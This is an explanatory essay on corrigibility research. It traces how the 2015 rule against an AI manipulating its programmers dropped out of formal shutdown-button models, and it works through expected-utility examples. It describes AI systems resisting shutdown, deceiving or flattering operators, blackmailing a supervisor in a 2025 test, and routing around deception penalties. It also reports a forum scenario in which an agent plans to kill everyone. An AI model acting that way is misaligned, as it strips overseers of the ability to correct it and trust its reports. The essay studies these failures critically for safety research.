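# The 2015 rule that a correctable AI must not manipulate its programmers, and why later formal models left it out

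## Background: why an AI system might resist correction, and two ways it could do so

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, whether they want to shut it down or change its goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and set out four conditions in prose for a corrigible system. The second forbids the system to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The paper's mathematics dealt only with a button that shuts the system down, and most later formal work has kept that narrower focus.

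An ordinary program can't interfere when someone stops it to fix a bug. Soares and colleagues were considering systems that could foresee a correction and influence whether it happens. Their reason for expecting trouble from such systems comes from rational choice theory.

### Expected utility and the incentive to avoid correction

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome:

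EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the same three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella would be better, with an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

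An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Its utility function can reward anything, including the welfare of other people, and need not mention the agent's own survival. Survival can still matter as a means to whatever the function rewards. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot, without special precautions, would resist attempts to turn it off and would break into other machines to copy itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarised the argument about shutdown by saying that a robot that is off plays no chess, so one whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

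An example with invented figures shows how the incentive to resist arises. Suppose a machine's utility is the number of stamps it collects. It will collect 100 if it keeps running and none if its operators press the off button now, which they are 50% likely to do. If the machine does nothing, its expected utility is 50. Suppose it could instead block the way to the button, which would cut the chance of a press to 10% but take enough effort to reduce its collection to 90 stamps. Its expected utility would then be 0.9 × 90 = 81, so an expected-utility maximiser would block the button. The same kind of incentive arises for any goal that the machine serves better by running than by standing idle. If shutdown served the goal better, the machine would have an incentive to provoke a press.

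Changing the machine's goal raises the same difficulty as switching it off. In an example from *Corrigibility*, a page of Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, the operators want to alter a stamp collector so that it collects bottle caps. The machine ranks futures by its present utility function, which counts stamps, and the alteration would lead to a future with fewer of them. Telling the machine that its makers had always meant it to collect bottle caps doesn't help. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent maximising one utility function still rates the change by that function, even after learning that its programmers intended another.

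Researchers call a sub-goal that is useful for a very wide range of final goals a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes "a very wide range" precise by imagining a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asking whether an agent with that function would more likely than not pursue the sub-goal. Tarsney, who treats self-preservation as one form of seeking power, finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent, but also proves that many choices cannot be ranked by power unless one knows something about the agent's goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), that in certain environments, including ones where the agent can be shut down, the best strategies for most reward functions keep options open. They warned that trained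 systems seldom follow the best strategy and that their theorems prove nothing about what a real superintelligent system would do.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection, distinguishing the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a good chance of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also count. Expected-utility theory can accommodate such scruples by including them in the utility function. The dispute is therefore largely about which utility functions real systems will have, and about whether a utility function describes them well at all. Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption that one does. For someone designing a corrigible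 system, the incentive to resist correction is a problem even at modest odds. Soares and colleagues wanted a system without that incentive, and thought it unwise to build one that would resist its makers if it could.

### Acting on the machinery and acting on the people

The stamp collector could do more than block the path to the button. According to Soares and colleagues, a sufficiently capable agent might disable the shutdown code, physically keep people from the button, build new agents that have no button, or psychologically manipulate the programmers into leaving the button alone. The first three act on machinery or physical access to it, while manipulation acts on the people who decide whether to press the button. Manipulation takes many forms, such as lying, flattery, threats or withholding facts.

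*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an example of each route from 2025 tests of language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that the command for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to keep answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. This suggests that the resistance came more from confusion over conflicting instructions than from a settled drive to stay on.

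In the other test, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad stresses that such evidence is limited, and a staged scenario gives little indication of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The test does show that a model can try to avoid shutdown by pressuring a person without anyone suggesting it.

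### Deception and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers also count causing someone to keep a false belief they already hold. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring so that strangers will think he is married deceives them without speaking. A person can also deceive by staying silent. On a fairly plain reading of "intentionally", an expected-utility maximiser deceives intentionally when it chooses an act because the false belief raises its expected utility.

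True statements can also deceive. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this active use of truthful statements to mislead "paltering" and distinguish it from telling falsehoods and from passively leaving out relevant facts. An AI system could do the same. If asked whether it has exceeded any of its limits this week, it might truthfully reply that it passed Monday's audit and not mention Tuesday's breach, and a check that looked only for false statements would miss the deception.

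Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and considers other tactics. He could make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. Some theories define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A strict reading of this definition excludes guilt and nagging, which the victim usually notices and thinks about, while a loose reading includes dressing smartly for a job interview. Theories that define manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, have trouble explaining nagging, which need not fool anyone. Theories that define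 it as pressure cover nagging well but not pure misdirection. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover every case.

As a working definition, to manipulate a person is to influence their beliefs, wishes or choices in a way that bypasses or corrupts their judgment. For example, a host might get a guest to stay when she wants to go home early by making her feel, without good reason, that leaving would be a betrayal. The boundaries of the concept are vague. Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. On that view the blackmail of the supervisor is closer to coercion, but Arbital's page counts coercing the programmers as one way of manipulating them.

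Raz's mention of preferences matters because an influence can change what someone wants without changing their beliefs about the facts. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons seize with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. That man may have no false beliefs about orange squash. Likewise, a system might flatter its operator for months without telling her anything untrue, until she grew so attached to it that she would not consider replacing it or want to correct the faults she knew it had.

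### The button and the person

Instead of blocking the way to the button, the stamp collector could tell its operators a reassuring lie. If the lie, like blocking, leaves it with the equivalent of ten fewer stamps and reduces the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected utility is again 0.9 × 90 = 81. The two acts are equally good for the machine, and they are identical in a model that records only the chance of a press and the stamps collected.

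From here on, manipulating the button means changing the chance that someone presses the shutdown button, by any physical or psychological means. Manipulating the person means influencing someone in the way defined earlier, whether or not a button is involved. An act can do both or only one.

| What the AI system does | Manipulates the button | Manipulates the person |
|---|---|---|
| Locks the door to the room with the button | Yes | No |
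| Lies about a fault so that the operator will not press | Yes | Yes |
| Reports truthfully that it has repaired a fault, which reassures the operator | Yes | No |
| Frightens customers into buying, with no effect on whether anyone presses | No | Yes |

The truthful report belongs with the other examples, even though few people would call it manipulation, because we can't tell from a probability alone why it changed. Soares and colleagues noticed the same problem with their own formula, which counts an action as manipulative if it makes a press of the shutdown button less likely while setting back the agent's other goals. An agent that did extra work to make a new sub-agent corrigible, and so convinced its programmers that it was safe, would fit the formula without having manipulated anyone.

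The frightened customers are the more serious case for a rule against manipulation. A safeguard that removed every incentive to affect the button would not protect them, nor would it protect the programmers if the system frightened them about something unrelated to the button. The second of the four conditions does cover the programmers, because it forbids manipulating or deceiving them and does not mention a button.

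### Prose requirements, formal requirements and toy models

"Do not manipulate your programmers" is a requirement in prose. People can apply it to cases and argue about the hard ones, but nobody can prove that a design satisfies it until someone defines exactly what counts as manipulation. A formal requirement is a condition on mathematical objects, such as "the agent never gains expected utility by changing the chance that its shutdown button is pressed". Given a utility function and a set of probabilities, one can prove that the condition holds or find a case where it fails.

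This precision requires leaving things out, as the umbrella example shows. The calculation reduces the walk to two acts, two states of the weather and three outcomes, and leaves out everything else. A button press is easy to include because it either happens or does not. To represent an act that corrupts the operator's judgment, a model would need some representation of what she believes and wants, and of how she would have decided without the interference.

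The 2015 paper uses a toy model, which keeps only a few features of a problem so that researchers can work it out completely. In this model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. A method that fails here is unlikely to work in a richer setting. Success is weaker evidence because it covers only the features in the model, which represents the programmers only as a probability of pressing the button that depends on the agent's first action.

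Soares and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They did not expect to use these methods to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents, and they thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs. They hoped to learn from the button how an agent must reason to avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers. Why did later models stay with the button, and what did the study of corrigibility lose as a result?

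## The 2015 paper: four conditions in prose, five requirements in mathematics

The focus began to narrow from programmers to a shutdown button in *Corrigibility* itself. Besides the four conditions in prose, the paper has a second list of requirements, which its theorems address and which mentions only the button. The abstract follows this narrower list. It describes an analysis of utility functions that make an agent shut down without preventing or causing a button press, and it doesn't use the words "manipulate" or "deceive". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprinted the abstract in full in *New paper* (2014), the post that released the work on 18 October 2014.

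### The conditions in prose

According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible system must meet at least these conditions:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tell the programmers.
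4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The words "at least" leave the list open. "Corrigibility" also warns that most utility functions would give the system a reason to break the anti-manipulation clause. An agent that maximises one function, U, and learns that its programmers intended another, U\*, has a reason to hide the difference. In the worst case, it might maximise U\* until it was powerful enough to escape correction, and only then turn to U. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Until then, the agent would deceive its programmers by behaving well, and would not need to interfere with a shutdown button.

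Arbital's page on corrigibility distinguishes deceiving programmers from manipulating them. An agent deceives its programmers if it keeps them from noticing that it is maximising the wrong function. It manipulates them if it convinces them that they prefer the wrong function, or coerces them into leaving it in place. The page keeps the ban on both and adds that the agent must not obscure its thought processes. It moves repair of the shutdown button to a stronger, optional form of corrigibility, because designers might not want a system that helps with its own shutdown.

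### The requirements on a utility function

For the mathematics, Soares and colleagues chose a single form of correction. Their agent maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. The programmers have written a normal utility function, a first attempt at stating their goals that may contain mistakes, and a second function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function that makes the agent behave corrigibly towards its button. The authors write that they are not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails, but that the combined function must meet at least five desiderata:

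1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the normal utility function.

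| Condition in prose | Nearest desideratum | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Shut down on a press; no incentive to prevent one | Changes to the system's goals; active help |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | No incentive to prevent or cause a press | All manipulation and deception with some other aim |
| Repair safety measures or report the breakage | None | The whole condition |
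| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system or shut it down | Sub-agents and successors must obey shutdown commands | Every correction except shutdown |
| None | Otherwise maximise the normal utility function | |

The five desiderata include no separate rule against manipulation. They rule it out only when it would serve to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Suppose the programmers are not considering a shutdown but are deciding whether to rewrite the agent's goals, and the agent talks them out of it with a false account of its test results. The agent has broken the anti-manipulation clause but met all five desiderata, because no one was going to press the button.

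The two lists also differ in that the clause prohibits attempts to manipulate the programmers, while the desiderata prohibit incentives. This makes the mathematics stricter than the prose about the button. An agent with every reason to lie about the button but no opportunity would satisfy the clause, but its utility function would fail the mathematical test.

The third desideratum also rules out any incentive for the system to bring about its own shutdown, whereas the prose conditions would let it honestly ask its makers to switch it off. Thorstad drops this requirement from a later version of the shutdown problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The fifth desideratum is meant to keep the agent useful, but it is in tension with the fourth. The paper leaves open how much time and effort an agent that must otherwise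 maximise its normal utility may spend on making sure that its sub-agents will obey. It does rule out "at all costs", because such an agent might squander resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

Later authors differed over whether the four conditions or the five requirements defined corrigibility. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) uses corrigibility "as defined by Soares et al." and renders it as three statements, all about the button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases the five requirements under the heading "Corrigibility", although its own design brings truthfulness back as a separate goal. *Human Control* (2023) instead quotes the four conditions, and *Corrigibility in AI systems*, an early research proposal by Russell and LaVictoire, defines corrigible agents as those with no incentives to manipulate, resist or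 deceive their operators. Thorstad lists all four conditions but sets non-deception aside as beyond the scope of the discussion. The clause against manipulation thus remained in written descriptions of corrigibility but was not part of the formal problem that most people worked on.

### Action, button, action

In the paper's toy model, the agent takes a first action, a1, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a final action, a2. Its utility, U(a1, o, a2), depends on both actions and the observation, o.

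The agent plans backwards. For each first action and each observation, it works out which final action would give the most utility. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility:

E[U; a1] = Σ p(o; a1) × U(a1, o, best a2), summed over the possible observations o.

The term p(o; a1) is the probability of observation o given the agent's first action, a1. The simplest version has only two observations, "pressed" and "not pressed".

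To capture the reason for the anti-manipulation clause, a model must represent more than the probability that the programmers press the shutdown button. It must also represent the agent's utility function, the one the programmers intended, and their belief about whether the two are the same. The paper's model has no symbol for the intended function or the belief. *Corrigibility* describes the normal utility function as potentially flawed, but the model doesn't represent the flaw, so the agent has nothing to conceal.

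The function that rewards shutdown is simple too. After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives a high value if its final action counts as shutting down and a low value if it does not. Soares and colleagues admit that in reality nobody has such a function ready. A system that is partway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its heavy machinery at once, but if it had to dismantle its work first, parts of it would stay active for hours or days. The toy model sets this difficulty aside to focus on how to combine the two functions.

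### When manipulation pays

The obvious combination uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. The problem is that the agent's behavior then depends on the relative scale of the two functions. Doubling every number in a single utility function, or adding 100 to each, does not change an agent's choices. The shutdown function alone therefore works equally well whether it assigns 1 or 1,000 to shutting down, as long as it assigns less to carrying on. Once the functions are combined, the size of that number matters because the agent can compare it with what it would gain by running.

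To show how, the authors compare a default action with what they call a "manipulative action". The manipulative action satisfies two inequalities:

- its value under the normal utility function, supposing that nobody presses, is lower than the default's;
- the chance of a press is also lower than under the default.

The agent thus gives up something it values to make the programmers less likely to press the button. The paper gives the examples of deceiving them and physically keeping them from the button.

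Theorem 1 states that if the shutdown reward is below a certain threshold, the agent prefers the manipulative action to the default. To prove it, let v be the normal value of the default and q the chance that nobody presses after it. The manipulative action costs k, so its normal value is v − k, and it raises the chance of no press by d, to q + d. Both k and d are greater than zero. Let c be the shutdown reward. Because c exceeds the payment for carrying on, the agent will shut down after a press and receive c. The expected utilities are:

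Default: q × v + (1 − q) × c

Manipulative: (q + d) × (v − k) + (1 − q − d) × c

Subtracting the default from the manipulative action leaves

d × (v − k − c) − q × k.

The first term is what the agent gains by more often receiving v − k instead of c. The second is what it wastes in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The difference is positive exactly when

c < (v − k) − q × k / d.

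The right-hand side is the threshold, which proves the theorem.

Suppose the default has a normal value of 10, the manipulative action has a normal value of 9, and manipulation cuts the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Then k is 1, q is 0.5 and d is 0.4, so the threshold is 9 − 0.5 × 1 / 0.4 = 7.75. With a shutdown reward of 7, the default yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 and the manipulative action yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the agent manipulates. With a reward of 8, the default yields 9.0 and the manipulative action 8.9, so the agent does not manipulate.

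Raising the reward further creates the opposite problem. According to Theorem 2, above another threshold the agent will give up some normal value to make a press more likely. For example, an action with a normal value of 9 that raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 beats the default once the shutdown reward exceeds 10.25.

| Shutdown reward | Default | Pay 1 to make a press less likely | Pay 1 to make a press more likely | The agent's choice |
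|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 | Make a press less likely |
| 8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 | Default |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 | Make a press more likely |

Soares and colleagues regard the bottom row as potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building systems whose goal is to shut down. It treats this risk as a major challenge to the proposal but argues that it isn't so serious, because a system with access to its off-button will just push it.

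In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 leaves the agent with no incentive to manipulate whether the button is pressed, but the safe range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 10, the most utility the agent can get if nobody presses the button. "Corrigibility" therefore proposes setting the reward equal to that maximum, an idea that utility indifference generalises.

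### What the formula counts as manipulation

"Corrigibility" notes that its two inequalities are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Its example of an honest act that satisfies both is taking extra trouble to build a corrigible sub-agent, which reassures the programmers. Suppose, using the same numbers as in the example of the lie, that a carelessly built sub-agent leaves the agent with a normal value of 10 and a 0.5 chance of a button press, while a carefully built one leaves it with 9 and a 0.1 chance. With a shutdown reward of 7 the agent builds the sub-agent carefully, but with a reward of 8 it builds it carelessly. Raising the reward to remove the agent's reason to lie therefore also removes a reason to do what the fourth desideratum asks for.

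A forum post, *A Question about Corrigibility (2015)*, asks whether this remark undermines the whole project. If a manipulative act and an honest one have the same mathematical form, a proof that an agent never performs the first also proves that it never performs the second. The objection doesn't affect Theorem 1, because one manipulative act that fits the formula, such as lying about a fault, is enough to show that a low shutdown reward is unsafe. It is a problem for any proof that an agent won't manipulate its programmers. An agent that never gives up reward to lower the chance of a press will also never give up reward to earn its programmers' trust, if that trust makes them less likely to press.

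Some manipulation also doesn't fit the formula. The first inequality requires the agent to make a sacrifice, which excludes the easiest cases, lies that require none. Yet if such a lie lowered the chance of a press to 0.1, it would be more tempting than the lie that requires a sacrifice, and the agent in the example would tell it at any shutdown reward below 10. The formula includes the sacrifice because it makes the theorem striking that the agent would give something up to avoid a press.

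If frightening its customers with a lie raised the agent's normal value from 10 to 11 and left the chance of a button press at 0.5, its expected utility would rise by 0.5 whatever the shutdown reward, so it would tell the lie. Neither inequality holds in this case. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports a similar result in a more developed model. It extends the 2015 list to six desiderata, but an agent that provably satisfies all of them may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

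### The argument against penalising deception

The most direct way to put the anti-manipulation clause into a utility function would be to penalize manipulation and deception. Before introducing their model, Soares and colleagues considered this, along with penalties for blocking access to the button and for building agents without one. They judged the approach "generally unsatisfactory".

"Corrigibility" describes an agent that maximises U, believes that its programmers intended U\*, and expects that they may try to change it. The agent benefits if they keep thinking that U and U\* are the same. A penalty on acts that meet the programmers' definition of deception makes those acts less valuable, but the agent would still gain just as much from the programmers' mistake. It therefore has an incentive to look for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that the definition doesn't cover. Arbital's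 page calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

The earlier numbers illustrate this. With a shutdown reward of 7, the lie beat the default by 8.8 to 8.5. Suppose the programmers subtract 1 from the normal value of any act that meets their definition of deception. The lie is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9, so the agent chooses the default instead. But suppose the definition covers only false statements, and the agent could mislead the programmers with a selection of true ones. Even if this left the chance of a press at 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the lie, it would be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, which is still more than the default, so the agent would choose to mislead them this way.

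The authors also object to the search itself. They think it is a mistake to build an agent that looks for ways around the penalty, even if we expect it to find none, because its interests are opposed to those of its programmers. They compare it to a toaster that burns bread to a crisp, which should not be fixed by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

One reply to this argument is that a penalty could apply to results rather than to a list of methods, for instance to any act that leaves a programmer with a false belief. This would cover the misleading selection of truths, but it would also penalize a truthful explanation that the programmer misunderstood. It would miss the flattery that makes an operator too fond of a system to replace it, since she may believe nothing false. A definition broad enough to include such flattery would have to distinguish good from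 bad ways of changing what someone wants, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do so.

Another reply is to make the penalty very large and leave the definition of deception vague. Suppose the penalty is 100, and the agent is unsure whether some trick counts as deception. If the trick would otherwise be worth 8.8 against the default's 8.5, a chance of just over 0.3% that it counts is enough to deter the agent. The paper doesn't discuss this deterrent. The same caution, though, would stop the agent from giving an honest report that had a similar chance of falling under the definition. The agent would also have a strong reason to find out exactly what counted as deception, which is the kind of search the paper was concerned about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes further and ranks truthfulness above the agent's ordinary task, so that no amount of success at the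 task can make up for a lie. This settles how large the penalty should be, but someone must still define what counts as a lie.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the agent adds up the value of each available act and picks the one with the highest total. Some commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints later writing by MIRI on the subject, denied that expected utility theory describes people, companies or language models well, and one held that rule-following explains some very common behaviour better. Another answered that the theory's theorems are still the best available for modelling rational agents. The dispute matters because a person who is honest by habit doesn't look for a deception that the rule fails to mention. If training against deception produced such a habit in the agent, it wouldn't look for one either. If training produced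 something closer to a penalty for being caught, the argument would apply in full. Soares and colleagues offer no experiment to show which to expect, and they present their conclusion as a judgement about what seems unlikely to work.

For an agent that does maximise expected utility, I think the argument holds against any penalty whose definition of deception has gaps that the agent can find. The 2015 paper instead removes the incentive. With a shutdown reward of 10, the agent gains nothing by lying or by selecting truths to mislead, and the programmers don't have to define deception as they would for a penalty, which is a considerable advantage. But this removes only what the agent could gain by influencing the button. It doesn't affect the agent that gains by frightening its customers or the one that tries to keep its goals. To remove every incentive to deceive, the programmers would need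 to know everything the agent could gain by deception, and the 2015 model deals only with the button.

### What the button was meant to teach

Soares and colleagues did not present the button as a replacement for the clause. They called shutdown a brute form of correction that shows the problems of corrigibility "in miniature". They wanted their utility functions to discourage certain behaviours, and the one they named was manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button. They hoped to learn from the button how to avert manipulation and deception, and they expected incentives for both to be difficult to prevent in whatever framework eventually replaced theirs. They considered averting these incentives crucial for any system meant to have great capability and autonomy.

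Two of the four authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later gave a fuller account in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the problem was really about an agent that learns its preferences by observing people, with the button supplying one more yes-or-no answer. Such an agent might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict where all its learning would end up, adopt that result at once and ignore the people trying to tell it that they had made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares somewhat regret having framed the problem as one of shutdown.

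On this account, the model included manipulation from the start, because manipulating the button meant manipulating what people told the machine. That stand-in is reasonable for an agent that wants a particular answer, but it works less well for an agent that spoils the answer without caring which answer it gets. Suppose the operators press the button whenever they find a serious fault, which happens half the time. The agent then sends them so many contradictory reports that they give up and toss a coin instead. The chance of a press is still 0.5. If sending the reports saves the agent a little effort, its expected utility goes up, and it has had no incentive to prevent or cause a press. The button still works, but nobody can tell from a press whether there is a fault.

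## Indifference methods: an agent with no stake in the button can still manipulate

The shutdown reward of 10 removes the agent's incentive to influence the button only while 10 is also the most it can get by running. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 by running, it has a reason to prevent a press, whereas if it loses most of its resources and can expect less than 10, it has a reason to provoke one. Soares and colleagues therefore turned to utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, had proposed in 2010. This method adjusts the compensation so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button.

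### The correction term

Write a1 for the agent's first action, as before, N for the normal utility function and S for the one that rewards shutting down. Utility indifference combines them as follows:

- if nobody presses, U = N
- if somebody presses, U = S + f(a1)

The correction term is

f(a1) = E[N given no press; a1] − E[S given a press; a1].

The first part is a bonus that gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. The correction doesn't depend on the final action, so after a press the agent can no longer change it and picks whichever final action S ranks highest. An agent that observes a press therefore behaves as the shutdown function requires, which is Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper.

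Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Let v be an action's normal value given that nobody presses, s its expected value under the shutdown function given a press, and q the chance that nobody presses. The correction is then v − s, and the action's expected utility is

q × v + (1 − q) × (s + v − s) = v.

Both q and s cancel out, so the agent ranks its first actions by the normal value they would have if nobody pressed the button.

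In the earlier example, a fixed shutdown reward of 7 made the lie better than the default. Under utility indifference, the agent compares the normal values of the two acts, 9 for the lie and 10 for the default, and chooses the default. It would do the same if the lie's normal value were only a thousandth of a unit lower, because it won't give up any normal value to change the chance of a press.

Cancelling s causes another problem. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose software that ignores shutdown commands has a normal value of 10, software that obeys them has a value of 9.9 because it takes a little longer to write, and machinery that keeps running after the button is pressed would lower the shutdown function by 1,000. The correction term fully offsets that loss, so the agent compares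 only 10 with 9.9 and writes the software that ignores the button. Such an agent shuts itself down on command but won't give up any normal value to make sure that the things it builds do the same.

### Influencing when people press

Theorem 4 does not rule out an incentive for the agent to prevent or cause a press. The normal value v is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, so the agent can raise v by changing which cases those are.

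The paper's example is a coin toss. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, the button stays unpressed either way, and the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected normal utility given no press is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the correction term gives the agent the same 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so doubles its expected utility to 10, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

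By the same reasoning, the agent removes an arm that someone has already built to press the button on heads. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises this to 5.

Programmers can have the same role as that second arm. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers might tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it regards as very good news. The agent judges the news by its normal utility function, which may be mistaken, so this could be when they should press the button. The agent would then have "an incentive to modify the programmers to alter that tendency". In the coin example, if the programmers press after every outcome worth 10, the agent expects 0. It expects 5 if it persuades them never to press, and 10 if it persuades them to press only after failures.

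Utility indifference thus makes the overall chance of a press irrelevant to the agent, but how presses are connected to other events still matters to it. The paper compares this fault to what the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news, which means choosing an act because learning that one had done it would be good news. It suggests that the agent might instead reason about what would happen if somebody set the button one way or the other, but leaves this idea to later work.

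### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor developed a version of that idea in 2016. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, calls it causal indifference. In the notation used here, the agent chooses the plan that maximises

E[N given do(no press)] + E[S given do(press)].

The expression do(no press) means that something outside the model keeps the button unpressed, whatever the agent, the programmers or a mechanical arm would otherwise have done. The agent prepares for both settings of the button but ignores any effect its actions have on which one occurs.

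This removes the reason to build the arm. Holding the button unpressed gives the agent no information about the coin, so the expected normal utility is 5 with or without the arm. Programmers who press after good news are no longer an obstacle either, because the calculation overrides their decision. The agent also writes construction software that obeys shutdown commands, because software that ignores them would gain 0.1 in the first term and lose 1,000 in the second.

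A comment in the forum discussion *Stop button towards a causal solution* works through a similar proposal from the agent's point of view. The agent has had bad luck and would now gain more from being shut down, so it considers frightening people into wanting to press the button. It gives up the idea because a wish it caused doesn't count towards the shutdown reward. But the next day in the scenario, it sets up machinery to kill everyone in pursuit of its ordinary goal.

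Designers must also decide what the agent should be indifferent to. According to the forum post *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, a known flaw of these methods is that the AI doesn't mind whether people succeed or fail when they try to change its utility function. If they failed, they would probably panic, try again and attempt to shut it down. The post argues for indifference between people choosing one utility function and people choosing another, and it looks for a method with "a certain urge towards non-interference in human choices". That comes closer to the concern of the anti-manipulation clause, because it deals with what people choose rather than whether a button is pressed.

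### Manipulation as a by-product of the task

Suppose an agent sends its operator a weekly report on its own work, and its normal utility function counts her rating of the report. If the agent writes a plain report, its normal value is 10. She reads the report carefully and presses the shutdown button if she finds a serious fault, which happens with probability 0.5. If the agent instead praises her judgment in the report and assures her that a person of her experience needn't check the details, she rates it more highly. The normal value is then 12, and the probability that she presses the button falls to 0.1.

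Under utility indifference, the plain report has an expected utility of 10 and the flattering one 12, however likely the programmer is to press the button, so the agent flatters her. Causal indifference ranks the reports the same way, because shutting down is worth the same after either one. If she presses the button anyway, the agent shuts down at once.

| Report | Normal value | Chance of a press | Expected utility under utility indifference |
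|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Flattering, with a better rating | 12 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Flattering, with no better rating and extra effort | 9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Flattering, with no better rating and no extra effort | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

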